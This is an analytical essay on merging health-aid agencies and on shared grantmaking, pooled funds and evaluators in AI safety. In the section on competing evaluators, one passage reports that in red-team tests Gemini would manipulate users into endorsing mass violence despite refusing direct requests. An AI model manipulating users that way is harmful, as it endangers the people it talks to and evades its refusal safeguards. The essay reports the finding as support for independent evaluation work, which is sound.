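Even a simple database needs somebody to maintain it. OCHA's *Cluster coordination at national level* reports that dedicated capacity for managing information in clusters averaged only 50% in 2024, down from 52% the year before. Both figures predate the large funding cuts.

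## What happened when organizations merged

When the UN merges two relief clusters, it mostly combines meetings. Merging two organizations is harder, because someone must decide who will run the new one, which staff must go and what to do if a donor objects. Gavi and the Global Fund, two of the largest health agencies, have discussed closer ties for years but remain separate. In October 2026 the board of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, rejected a plan to close it. These cases help explain why mergers stall, but they are weaker evidence of what mergers achieve.

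### Why nonprofits rarely merge

Nobody owns a charity, so nobody can profit by agreeing to a merger. Suppose a company is worth $10 million on its own and $14 million as part of a larger rival. The rival can offer $12 million, and the owners will probably accept even if the chief executive loses her job. If two charities could do an extra $4 million worth of good by merging, the benefit would go to the people they serve, who usually have no vote. The board members do have one, but some of them would lose their seats, and the executives who advise them might lose their jobs.

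A company can make a merger easier by giving the departing executive a large payout, but Gooen noted that this is difficult for a nonprofit. Nonprofit mergers should therefore be easiest when one of the two leaders is about to leave anyway.

Donors can also make a merger harder. A grant for a particular project usually can't move to a new organization unless the funder agrees. If two charities have ten main donors between them, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. Even donors who agree may still restrict their money to the old projects.

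Weak companies eventually have to sell or close, but a weak nonprofit can continue for as long as somebody funds it. Muhammad Ali Pate, Donald Kaberuka and Peter Piot made a similar point in Think Global Health in January 2026 about the many partnerships that develop products for infectious diseases with little commercial market. Many of these partnerships are too small and compete hard for shrinking funds. Market forces are unlikely to consolidate them, so the three wanted funders to consider mergers.

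### A holding company for health funds

Their main proposal was much larger. Pate (Nigeria's health minister), Kaberuka (the African Union's top financing official) and Piot (a former head of UNAIDS) wanted to put Gavi and the Global Fund into a holding company. It would have one governing body and one secretariat, with several operating organizations below them to run the programmes. Countries would deal with one system for applications, grants, monitoring and evaluation.

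The holding company could also take in three smaller bodies: Unitaid, the Pandemic Fund, and the Global Drug Facility for tuberculosis. Roll Back Malaria and Stop TB, two single-disease partnerships, would become functions of the new body and the World Health Organization (WHO). The three would plan in 2026 and start the changes in 2027 or 2028.

A holding company avoids some of the problems of a full merger. Vaccine specialists and HIV specialists could keep their own teams, and separate legal entities would reduce the kind of shared risk that hurt Effective Ventures' projects. But a holding company may save less than a merger if the operating bodies keep their own managers and the new head office adds another layer of management.

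Pate and colleagues accepted that consolidation would help only if the organizations' missions fitted together and bureaucracy did not get worse. They also acknowledged that mergers have financial, human and operational costs, and are rarer among international organizations than among companies. One example they gave of the structure they had in mind is HealthXPartners, a holding organization that includes two health charities, Population Services International and the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation. The other is a 2019 alliance between two agricultural research centres, Bioversity and the International Center for Tropical Agriculture. They did not report whether either arrangement had saved money or improved the work.

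In *Consolidation may be the answer to more austere global health funding* (Herkewitz, 2026), Pete Baker, who works on health policy at the Center for Global Development, welcomed the proposal. He said a single institution with a broader mandate could be more efficient and better at building health systems. But he warned that a merger would be "very time consuming" and take a huge amount of leaders' effort, and that boards and staff might resist it. He wondered whether it would be easier to close the existing institutions and set up a new one that could also make loans.

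Under that alternative, creating a new fund would probably be easier than closing the old ones. Donors created the Global Fund partly because they had lost confidence in the WHO, but the WHO kept operating. If donors created a new fund and failed to close the old ones, countries would have one more institution to deal with.

### Gavi and the Global Fund

The two funds already share a building in Geneva. In September 2024 they formed a working group with the Global Financing Facility, a health partnership linked to the World Bank. In May 2025 the Global Fund's board called for closer coordination with its partners, especially Gavi, partly to reduce transaction costs, according to the Global Fund (2025). The next month Nishtar promised to "explore radical options", and she and the Global Fund's chief, Peter Sands, set up a joint taskforce.

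Gavi's *Collaboration with The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (2025) sets out the taskforce's agenda, which ranged from sharing information about malaria grants to considering whether to merge technical teams, change how the funds were governed and restructure the two secretariats. The taskforce hoped to finish analysing the more ambitious options by the end of 2025.

Even some modest plans proved difficult. The funds had intended to start their malaria support at the same time in certain countries and to explore joint applications, but by early 2026 staff had concluded that this wasn't feasible, according to a Global Fund board paper. Countries time their Global Fund applications to suit national planning, while Gavi's timetable depended on when it finalized vaccine budgets. The funds decided instead to give each country a package of information about the malaria money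 available.

They also missed their deadline for deciding whether to buy things such as IT services together. In July 2025 they planned to decide by the end of September. The February 2026 paper shows that they had compared their spending and agreed on next steps, but staff had not yet made a recommendation.

Their different funding periods are a more basic obstacle. Donors pledge money to the Global Fund for three years at a time and to Gavi for five. Both current periods began in 2026. If the funds keep these lengths, their periods will not start in the same year again until 2041.

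Staff had planned to assess the impact, feasibility and risks of structural options in the first quarter of 2026. But Gavi's board and the two Global Fund committees gave mergers low priority in December 2025, before anyone had finished comparing their costs and benefits. The taskforce did not rule out returning to the idea.

The February paper lists good reasons to keep the funds separate: deep expertise, fairly agile organizations with focused missions, and the ability to raise money in separate rounds, so that each fund's work depends less on a single appeal. The disadvantages it lists are mostly familiar complaints about duplicated work.

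Staff also found less duplication than reformers might expect among the national committees that each fund requires to coordinate its support. When they compared committees in five countries, they found limited overlap in membership. Combining two committees would create a larger one, and only the few people who sit on both would attend fewer meetings.

By July 2026 the Global Fund (2026) had narrowed the joint work to five areas:

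- less paperwork over the life of a grant
- better-coordinated malaria support
- better-coordinated support for health systems
- possible joint work on tuberculosis
- savings in office functions such as finance and IT

None of these is a merger. Gavi's staff put the subject on their board's July agenda "for information", and their paper, *Collaboration with the Global Fund* (2026), describes the collaboration as moving into implementation.

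Tuberculosis became the immediate priority because the funds' work will overlap more if new vaccines succeed. Gavi would be the natural buyer of a vaccine, and the Global Fund already pays for tuberculosis programmes. The two had faced the same problem with the malaria vaccine, and Gavi's board did not want to repeat it. Several Global Fund board members warned against spending more time on broad structural reform while the fund's own future was under discussion, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

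The Global Fund then passed up a good opportunity to merge. Sands was leaving, so the two funds could have shared a chief executive without forcing anyone out. In October 2026 the board instead appointed Mark Dybul, who had led the fund before. In his interview with Sassmannshausen, Dybul said that countries had far more technical and financial capacity than 25 years earlier. He wanted to build on that capacity and thought doing so mattered more than mergers in Geneva.

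Dybul has an obvious interest in keeping his organization separate, but his argument has some force. If a health ministry can make donors follow its plan, the number of agencies in Geneva matters less. Ministries with little money or few skilled staff may not be able to do this, and Dybul himself said that some countries would take much longer than others.

### The plan to close UNAIDS

UNAIDS coordinates the HIV work of ten UN agencies and the World Bank. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 as part of UN80, a programme of cost-cutting and reform. The WHO, the UN Development Programme and the Global Fund would take over its functions.

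The UNAIDS board asked a working group to study the options. Some people wanted a decision by June 2026 and others feared moving too fast, so the group agreed to publish an interim report in June and its final advice by late October, according to Ravelo's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls*. The group recommended keeping a smaller organization. The board agreed on 26 October, Cullinan (2026) reported in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*. The decision was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

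Under the working group's plan, the UNAIDS secretariat would keep four jobs: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The cosponsors would do most of the technical work. UNAIDS would gradually hand over much of its work within countries to national institutions.

UNAIDS had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, with only 19 left at its Geneva headquarters, without merging or closing. Closing its secretariat would save the UN and its donors at most $85.1 million a year, its budget for 2026, and less if other agencies had to hire people to take over the work. The smaller UNAIDS may cost more than expected in the short term, because it still has to produce a costed plan and move work to eleven other bodies.

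The board's decision doesn't prove that UNAIDS is worth keeping, since boards rarely vote to abolish their own organizations. But some of the people who rely on its work also feared disruption. According to UNAIDS (2026), health ministers from southern Africa, where the burden of HIV is very high, warned in November that disruptive reform could jeopardize the goal of ending AIDS as a public health threat by 2030.

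The decision came about thirteen months after the Secretary-General's proposal, and the transition has barely begun. Gavi and the Global Fund together spend about seventy times as much as the UNAIDS secretariat, so Baker's warning about time seems well founded.

### Two broader reform efforts

The Accra Reset is a campaign led by countries in the Global South. It was launched in August 2025 at a summit in Ghana on African health sovereignty. It aims to give countries more control over health aid and make them less dependent on it. It also calls for global agencies to wind down functions that overlap over five to ten years. Piot, who helped write the holding-company proposal, sits on the campaign's panel on global health reform.

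Dybul told Sassmannshausen that people were "jumping straight to that one piece" of the Accra Reset. He thinks that countries first need support to manage without the outside money, and that the Global Fund's board will ultimately decide what happens to the fund.

The fund has already decided to give final grants in its next grant cycle to 61 disease programmes across 35 countries and to three programmes that cover several countries. It expects to stop funding another 21 programmes in 12 countries by the end of the following cycle. Its withdrawal reduces the number of donors in those countries, but patients may lose treatment if their governments can't replace the money. The Developing Country NGO Delegation, which represents charities on the fund's board, urged it to do much more to prepare countries for the withdrawal.

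The second effort has more official standing. In May 2026 the WHO's member states set up a one-year process to reform the whole system of health agencies, described in WHO's *Reforming the global health architecture*. A task force will recommend how to divide up roles, coordinate work and align funding. It can't make decisions itself. The WHO's member states and the boards of the other institutions will consider its recommendations.

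The WHO has named 23 members, of whom 14 represent governments. The other nine come from the agencies under review. Nishtar represents Gavi, and Ted Chaiban, who helped write the plan to merge the humanitarian clusters, represents UNICEF. These nine know how the agencies work, but they may be reluctant to recommend closing their own.

The Multilateral Organization Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) studied the mandates of nine international organizations and found that mandates expand but don't contract. It attributed this to the incentives created by how donors fund the agencies, how boards govern them and whom they answer to. According to the Global Fund, the study also found that these mandates don't fit together within countries. The fund objected that a study based on documents could miss much of what agencies do in the field. That is a fair objection about the agencies' performance,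 but it hardly weakens the finding that their official mandates keep growing.

In early December 2026, the main plans had reached the following stages:

| Plan | Stage reached | Who has the next decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gavi and Global Fund cooperation in five areas | Under way | Managers, or the two boards for larger changes |
| A merger or holding company for the two funds | Proposed, then given low priority | The two boards |
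| Closing UNAIDS | Rejected by its board | The board's chair will report to the UN's Economic and Social Council |
| A smaller UNAIDS | Approved, without a costed plan | The UNAIDS board |
| Winding down duplicative functions over 5–10 years | Proposed by the Accra Reset | Each institution's board |
| WHO-hosted reform process | Under way, with final recommendations due by May 2027 | WHO member states and the other institutions' boards |

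Almost every decision in the last column belongs to a body whose organization could shrink or disappear as a result. Pate and colleagues expected this, and thought "coalitions of the willing" would achieve more than individual boards. But a coalition can't merge two institutions over their boards' objections, and its main source of influence is money.

Before the latest funding rounds, the Center for Global Development's *Gavi and the Global Fund Replenishments* described reform of the two funds as "slow and marginal" and urged donors to tie their pledges to targets that an independent body could check. If the funds missed the targets, donors could send the money elsewhere, for example through the World Bank. That would give the funds a reason to change, but carrying out the threat might interrupt people's treatment. The next full round of pledges for the Global Fund is probably about two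 years away, and Gavi's is further off.

### What a merger would save and cost

Nobody has published a full estimate for merging Gavi and the Global Fund. The Global Fund has raised $12.68 billion for three years and Gavi just over $9 billion for five, or about $6 billion a year together. Gavi estimates that avoidable fragmentation accounts for 2–5% of spending, so a merger that eliminated all of it would save roughly $120 million to $300 million a year. The actual savings would probably be smaller, because the merged organization would still have to deal with other donors and agencies.

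A fairly small fall in donations would cancel the savings from a merger. Suppose a government gives $100 million a year to each fund. After a merger, it might consider $180 million generous for one organization. If all donors gave 5% less, the merged fund would lose $300 million a year, as much as the highest estimate of its savings. A merger could also attract donors who dislike duplication, but neither fund can know in advance whether it would.

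The disruption would start before the savings. Let $t$ be the number of years it takes to complete the merger, $d$ the percentage of the funds' work lost in each of those years, and $g$ the percentage gained in each later year. The number of years before the gains make up for the losses is

$$T = t + \frac{dt}{g}$$

If the merger takes two years and reduces the funds' work by 5% in each, a later gain of 3% a year would make up for the loss a little more than five years after the merger began. A 2% gain would take seven years, and a 1% gain would take twelve. These percentages are invented, but they show how merging the funds conflicts with another popular reform, the Accra Reset's proposal to wind down much of their work within five to ten years. A merger could take most of that time to make up for the lost work.

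The loss could have ordinary causes. Staff may look for other jobs while they wait to learn whether theirs will survive. Managers have to combine pay scales, computer systems and grant rules, which leaves them less time for malaria or vaccines. Preparing the taskforce's comparison of the two funds, which was only meant to establish how each one worked, involved about seventy people over five weeks.

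The timing could also favour a merger. The Global Fund restructured teams covering 75% of its workforce in 2025 and has to shrink further. In July 2026 it told its board that it had a $130 million gap in its operating budget, which it planned to close by cutting travel, simplifying procedures, automating some tasks and reorganizing teams. Gavi has also been cutting staff. If both must reorganize anyway, doing it together could be less disruptive than doing it separately now and merging later. But two organizations that are each losing experienced people may struggle to plan something so complicated.

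The funds already share a building and could get some of these savings by sharing more services, but progress has been slow. They took more than seven months to decide how to buy IT services. Supporters of a merger can argue that two separate managements will never finish combining services. Opponents can argue that the same slowness is a reason not to attempt a merger of two institutions that spend $6 billion a year.

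### Whether mergers improve health

These cases provide no good evidence that merging health organizations has improved anyone's health. Gavi and the Global Fund haven't merged, and Pate and colleagues gave no health results for HealthXPartners. Their examples of aid that reduced deaths among mothers and children are Rwanda and Ethiopia, where donors' money supported national reforms and primary care, and neither involved aid organizations merging.

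They also point out that annual child deaths fell from 10 million to under 5 million over 25 years, while donors were founding many of the institutions they now want to combine. Fragmentation therefore did not prevent very large gains, but this doesn't show that having many institutions was a good idea, because health funding also grew enormously over that period.

The best evidence that coordinating aid can save lives still comes from sector-wide approaches, in which donors remained separate organizations. A merger might produce the same benefit if it gave a health ministry one set of rules and one budget. If it only combined two headquarters and left their projects separate, there would be little reason to expect any change in clinics.

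The two funds could test this before deciding on a merger. They already share management units in Guinea, Chad and Malawi, and have begun to study what they can learn from them. They could introduce shared units in other countries at different times, ideally in an order decided by lottery. They could then measure whether officials spent fewer hours on reports and whether more children were vaccinated or treated for malaria, neither of which can be inferred from lower office costs in Geneva.

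## Which lessons carry over to AI safety

Proposals to consolidate health aid are mostly meant to save time for one group, the health ministry officials who deal with dozens of donors. The ministry can also lead the coordination of those donors. AI safety has no such body, so the burdens of having many organizations fall on several groups, and an arrangement that helps one group may not help the others.

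### Who pays in AI safety

Grant applicants bear much of the burden, and a long wait may hurt them more than the forms do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped taking applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. A five-person group with six months of money left at the deadline would have spent most of it before learning whether it could keep its staff. The fund also has a faster route in which, according to Manifund, around 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

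For funders, the scarce resource is people who can judge applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most depend on a tiny number of advisers. The post was a recruiting pitch for Coefficient Giving, which had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, ten donors who each investigate the same applicant use ten times as much of this scarce labour as one shared investigation would.

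Twenty half-hour meetings with advocates take a government official only ten hours a year, but if each advocate proposes something different, the official may conclude that the experts disagree and act on none of the proposals.

AI companies may have to deal with several outside evaluators, each wanting access to a model and some of an engineer's time. An extra evaluator can still be worth the trouble. In tests, the research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when it was made directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge was explaining why it chose to fund FAR.AI, so it had reason to pick a success, but even one such finding would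 justify many hours of an engineer's time.

### Competition for scarce staff

Competition for scarce staff, the harm with the best evidence in health aid, carries over only partly to AI safety. It matters most for people whom every organization needs. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes, argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, who run programmes and operations. Fifty new groups of five people would each need at least one generalist, while a few larger organizations could share them. Kairos trains generalists, so it has an interest in this claim.

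Funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Manifund found that by November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and had announced no winners from two funding rounds with decisions due that summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but the move is the kind of hiring that Knack and Rahman modelled among aid donors.

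Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. This adds people to the field if the new hires are engineers from AI companies, but if they come from other safety groups, it may mainly raise everyone's costs, as competing agencies did in Mozambique when they bid up health workers' allowances.

### Sharing equipment without sharing ideas

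Health aid mostly pays for methods that work, such as vaccines and bed nets, so a second charity offering the same thing in the same village adds little. Much of AI safety is research on unsolved problems, where a second group that tries a different method may succeed if the first fails. Evidence of waste among aid projects is therefore little help in deciding whether two research groups should merge.

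*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues for centralizing equipment while keeping a variety of ideas. Its model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists from many countries share machines that none of their groups could afford alone. The essay contrasts CERN with projects in which a government sets a narrow goal, such as building the atomic bomb. It also acknowledges that big shared projects provoke opposition. In the 1990s, prominent American physicists testified against a planned particle accelerator, arguing that it would take money from their own field, and the government cancelled it.

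The essay is an argument and not a study, but a simple example shows how sharing equipment can save money. Suppose ten groups each need 100 specialized chips for a quarter of the time, at unrelated times. If each group buys its own, they need 1,000 chips in total. A shared pool of 500 would be enough 98% of the time. Groups that rent computing by the hour already get much of this saving, so a shared facility would help most with things they can't easily rent, such as access to a company's unreleased models.

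### One application, many funders

Lightcone Commons is a platform meant to reduce the extra work created by having many AI safety funders. Applicants fill in one form with four required sections, and any participating funder can read it. The platform also imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so people who had applied there did not have to start again.

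Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains how the money is divided:

1. Evaluators investigate applications and list the projects they would fund, in order, with amounts.
2. Funders make similar lists of evaluators they trust, of projects, or of both.
3. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.
4. Anyone who changes a budget or list gives all the others a chance to respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves.

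Suppose a funder with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000, and another with $2 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 five to one, so the larger funder pays about $83,000 and the smaller one about $17,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Without a rule like this, each might hold back, hoping the other would pay.

Habryka estimates that a funder should set aside about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, compared with 50 to choose projects directly. The platform charges a 5% fee on top of grants, with discounts for large funders, and evaluators get 2 of the 5 percentage points. It now expects to move $45 million in its first round. The full fee on that amount would be $2.25 million, enough to pay about eleven people $200,000 each. The fee is good value if the evaluators find better projects than funders would have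 found anyway.

The platform has no results to judge yet. It had planned to announce recommendations around 23 October 2026. By 1 November it had published no list of grants, although at least one recipient had announced an award. It now hopes to hold a round every month.

Lightcone Commons's evaluators may also have to judge friends and competitors, because people who know the field well usually work in it. The evaluators include the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the platform, and a senior employee of Epoch AI. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement made a similar point about the money the fund was sending through the platform. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, relief agencies that helped choose grants from a pooled fund traded support for one another's projects. Lightcone Commons has some protection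 against this, because funders decide whom to trust and can read most of the evaluations.

No participant can veto another's grant. This lets funders with very different views use the same platform, but it also means they cannot stop the most optimistic funder from backing a harmful project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which developed the original version of this process, had trouble when it added a second funder in 2026. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said the change had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not passed on some applications its evaluators recommended. The company also asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later had to clarify that they could not approve or veto anything. Two funders can easily share an application form, but they take much longer to settle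 a disagreement about what to support.

grantmaking.ai tested a faster approach for small grants. Its reviewers planned to decide by 28 July 2026 on applications that arrived by 13 July, and individuals could apply without a legal entity, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the $1 million ran out after 33 grants, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. A shared system is especially useful for such applicants, because another funder can pick up an application that somebody has already reviewed. The organizers have not announced a second round.

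Grantees also promised to post public updates every quarter, which is a lot of reporting for an average grant of about $30,000. That would be reasonable if other funders accepted the same updates in place of their own forms.

### Pooled funds and who runs them

The Alignment Project is AI safety's closest equivalent to the pooled funds in health aid. It combines £27 million from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals before choosing 60 grantees.

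This two-stage process can save a lot of work. If a first application takes five hours and a full proposal another 30, applicants spent about 7,000 hours. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 24,000 hours on them. A single funder could also use two stages, but when funders pool, applicants go through them once instead of once per funder.

An earlier pool, the AI Safety Fund, had to change managers when its administrator closed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and the Meridian Institute ran it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, has managed the fund since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum announced new grantees that December and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow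 research projects. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

The change let the fund keep making grants but weakened its independence. The fund exists partly to support outside tests of the companies' models, and the companies' own association now manages it. That does not prove that the grants are biased, but a pooled fund for evaluators should name in advance a replacement administrator that the evaluators don't test.

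### Handing small grants to specialists

Coefficient Giving has been moving its small grants to organizations that know the recipients better. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it passed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos. It explained that student organizers needed more active support than it could provide, and that Kairos had experience supporting them.

During the handover, Kairos also merged Open Philanthropy's funding for student organizers with its own mentoring programme to create the Pathfinder Fellowship, so that an organizer could get both through one application. It kept funding at a similar level and allowed experienced organizers to ask for money alone.

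Kairos had already taken over SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, and in 2026 it took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops. Kairos (2026) reports that SPAR has grown fivefold under its management and that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months as public interest in AI risk increased, and Pathfinder inherited Open Philanthropy's programme. Even so, in January 2026 a staff of three was running two programmes that could easily have belonged to separate nonprofits. Moving a programme is much simpler than merging two organizations because nobody has to combine boards or agree on a new chief executive.

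The transfer of career grants to BlueDot was more gradual. From May 2026 Coefficient Giving and BlueDot evaluated applications together, with Coefficient making the final decisions, according to Coefficient's *Career development and transition funding*. This let Coefficient see whether BlueDot's judgement matched its own before giving up control. BlueDot took over in September. Coefficient had aimed to answer applicants within six weeks, and BlueDot's own career grants take 12 days on average.

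These transfers save a large funder's time and probably give small applicants better service. But the applicants still depend on Coefficient almost as much as before, because it supplies much of the money. Coefficient has given Kairos alone $50 million for two years.

### Sharing a legal home

Effective Ventures, the charity that ran into trouble after FTX collapsed, shows how a legal entity shared by many projects can outgrow its management. By November 2022 it hosted eleven projects and three independent researchers. The arrangement had helped some important organizations get started, including BlueDot and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, both now significant AI safety grantmakers.

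Zach Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* describes the weaknesses. Robinson became chief executive of the American branch in January 2023. Before the collapse, neither branch had a chief executive, and volunteer boards made the main decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the British projects, while the American branch had no full-time lawyer. There was also no policy for what to do if one project endangered the rest. Robinson still thinks fiscal sponsorship can work if the sponsor's management grows with its projects. He was partly describing reforms he had led, but his account of what was missing before he arrived is detailed and plausible.

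The boards decided to turn the projects into independent legal entities and close the umbrella. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours announced its departure in December 2023 and completed it in May 2025, about 17 months later. It now has two legal entities, each with a board (80,000 Hours, 2025). Anyone planning a merger should therefore work out how to undo it, because separating people who share contracts, bank accounts and a payroll may take longer than putting them together.

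Fiscal sponsorship carries less risk when the projects are small and similar. A student group with a small budget can do much less damage to its sponsor than a charity that handles millions of dollars. Student groups in Pathfinder that have no legal entity get one through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Organizers pay for food and room bookings with a card with a spending limit, which also simplifies their taxes.

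An organization can also operate under a parent organization's legal entity for a limited time. METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, began as a project called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit after what METR called an incubation period. Gooen recommends this route for new teams. METR's later growth shows that it can work, but not that METR would have done worse by starting alone.

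### A merger, then a closure

Two of Effective Ventures' projects, EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, decided to leave as one organization. They had been a single project between 2017 and 2020, and EA Funds planned to rejoin the centre on 1 July 2025. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, their leaders thought a small organization would find it very difficult to govern a grantmaking charity in several countries, and that EA Funds was most likely to survive inside the centre. The leaders accepted that the merger would reduce the centre's focus and might make it harder for the centre's competitors to get grants.

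It also caused immediate delays. The centre stopped processing new grants for two months, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait about twelve weeks, until at least August. Many employees were working on both the merger and the separation from Effective Ventures.

About a year later, in August 2026, the managers of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund closed it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons: other funders had entered the field, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and there was friction with the centre. Some of the grants the post's author found most exciting went to individuals, companies or policy-related work, and these created the most legal risk for the charity. The author had begun to avoid proposals the centre would find hard to handle.

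The merger was probably not the main cause. EA Funds had faced a similar legal review at Effective Ventures, and the fund's recorded giving had already fallen from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. But the case shows an easily missed drawback of small groups joining a larger one. The parent has more to lose from an unusual project, so its staff may reasonably refuse one that an independent group would have tried.

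The managers closed the fund well. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They passed applications to other funders if the applicants had agreed. They also retired the name, because they thought donors should judge the new manager on his own record. However, the charity evaluator Giving What We Can decided that it could not apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Donors who relied on that assessment must now wait for another or assess the new fund themselves.

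### Maps, lists and meetings

Public maps of AI safety help newcomers and donors find organizations, but they contain little about what each group plans to do next. In emergency relief, lists of planned projects proved more useful than general maps.

Research groups could keep a similar list of planned experiments. If ten interpretability groups each spent an hour a month updating it, they would spend 120 hours a year in total. The list would save as much time as it took if it prevented one accidental duplication of a 480-hour project every four years. Some researchers would hesitate to reveal an idea before publishing it, so the list might work best for routine jobs, such as building a standard test or collecting a dataset.

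Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared list that lets training programmes and employers exchange information about participants and job applicants who consent. Candidates can see everything in their profiles and leave at any time. The list could save promising people from starting again with each application, but one programme's mistaken assessment might influence every other programme and later employer.

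Meetings among advocates have achieved less. An organizer who worked on coordination between American AI safety groups found the effort somewhat helpful, but the groups had different funders, principles and interests. Learning about one another's work did not lead them to drop their own proposals for a common one. Health donors had the same experience with partnerships that relied on goodwill. A funder could offer extra money for a joint campaign, but the funder would then influence what the campaign asked for.

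### How long a merger takes to pay for itself

In an invented example, ten groups of five people merge. The merger takes up a fifth of everyone's time for the first year, a loss of 10 years of full-time work. After that, it saves five full-time administrative posts, so the new organization needs two more years to recover the loss. If the merger starts in January 2027, it breaks even at the end of 2029.

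Small changes to the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Case | FTE-years lost | Gain per year (FTEs) | Years of gains needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Half as much disruption | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI tools have already halved administrative work | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Staff also become 10% more productive | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Staff become 6% less productive | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Shared back office, no merger | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

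The 6% in the fifth row is the additional fall in patenting that Akcigit and Goldschlag found among inventors who joined large old firms. It may not apply to a research charity with 50 people, but it shows that a small effect on the quality of work can matter more than payroll savings. A shared back office saves less than a merger but breaks even sooner because it disrupts fewer people.

Whether two or three years is too long depends on how fast AI develops. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If only work done before then counts, the merger in the basic example loses 10 FTE-years and recovers none.

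Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect rapid technical progress and take the automation of AI research seriously. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that people and organizations change more slowly and will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, safety groups will have useful work for many years, and a good merger will have time to produce benefits.

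A simple calculation shows how strongly someone has to believe in the shorter timeline to reject the merger. Let $h$ be the chance, each year, that some event makes all later savings worthless. The savings start in the second year, so their expected total is

$$5(1-h) + 5(1-h)^2 + \dots = \frac{5(1-h)}{h}$$

When $h$ is one third, this equals the 10 FTE-years lost to the merger. At a 10% chance per year, the expected savings are 45 FTE-years, so the merger is worthwhile. At 50%, they are 5 FTE-years, half of what is lost. Somebody who thinks a forecast like the AI Futures Project's is right, and that human safety work will matter little afterwards, should avoid this merger. But the second belief doesn't follow from the first, since people may still need to run evaluations, advise governments and decide how to use the new systems.

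Short timelines also affect the alternatives to merging. Coefficient Giving says organizations need time to hire and plan, which is a reason to fund them now. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now start having an impact within five to nine months, compared with its earlier guess of one to three years. If this estimate for its best participants is roughly right, an organization with a spare year of staff time would probably do better to train people than to merge.

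### Matching the arrangement to the work

These are the arrangements that seem to suit each kind of work:

| Work | Arrangement | Strength of the support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administration | Shared payroll, finance and legal help, with risky projects in separate legal entities | Good for separating risks; the savings are probably modest |
| Training | Specialists take over small programmes; programmes share application forms | Moderate: there are working examples, but no comparison of results |
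| Policy | Separate groups that agree on particular requests | Weak: mostly argument and personal experience |
| Research | Separate teams with shared equipment and lists of planned work | Moderate for separate approaches, weak for the lists |
| Evaluation | Separate organizations with common minimum standards | Strong reasons for independence, but little measurement |

Training is the easiest work to consolidate. Programmes often teach similar material to similar people, and someone who misses one can join another. But several programmes should keep making their own selections, even if they share an application form. If three programmes each have an independent 50% chance of accepting a good candidate, that candidate has an 88% chance of getting at least one place. If all three rely on the same score, the chance may be little better than 50%.

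Policy groups have more reason to stay separate, since some may want to stop the development of advanced AI while others want to regulate it. They could still coordinate on a specific bill, for example by sending one technical expert to answer officials' questions for several groups. Nothing in the aid literature shows that this would change a law, but it would take few resources to try.

Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they test and of one another. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 91%. If they merge and run a single test, the chance is still 70% unless the combined team does better work.

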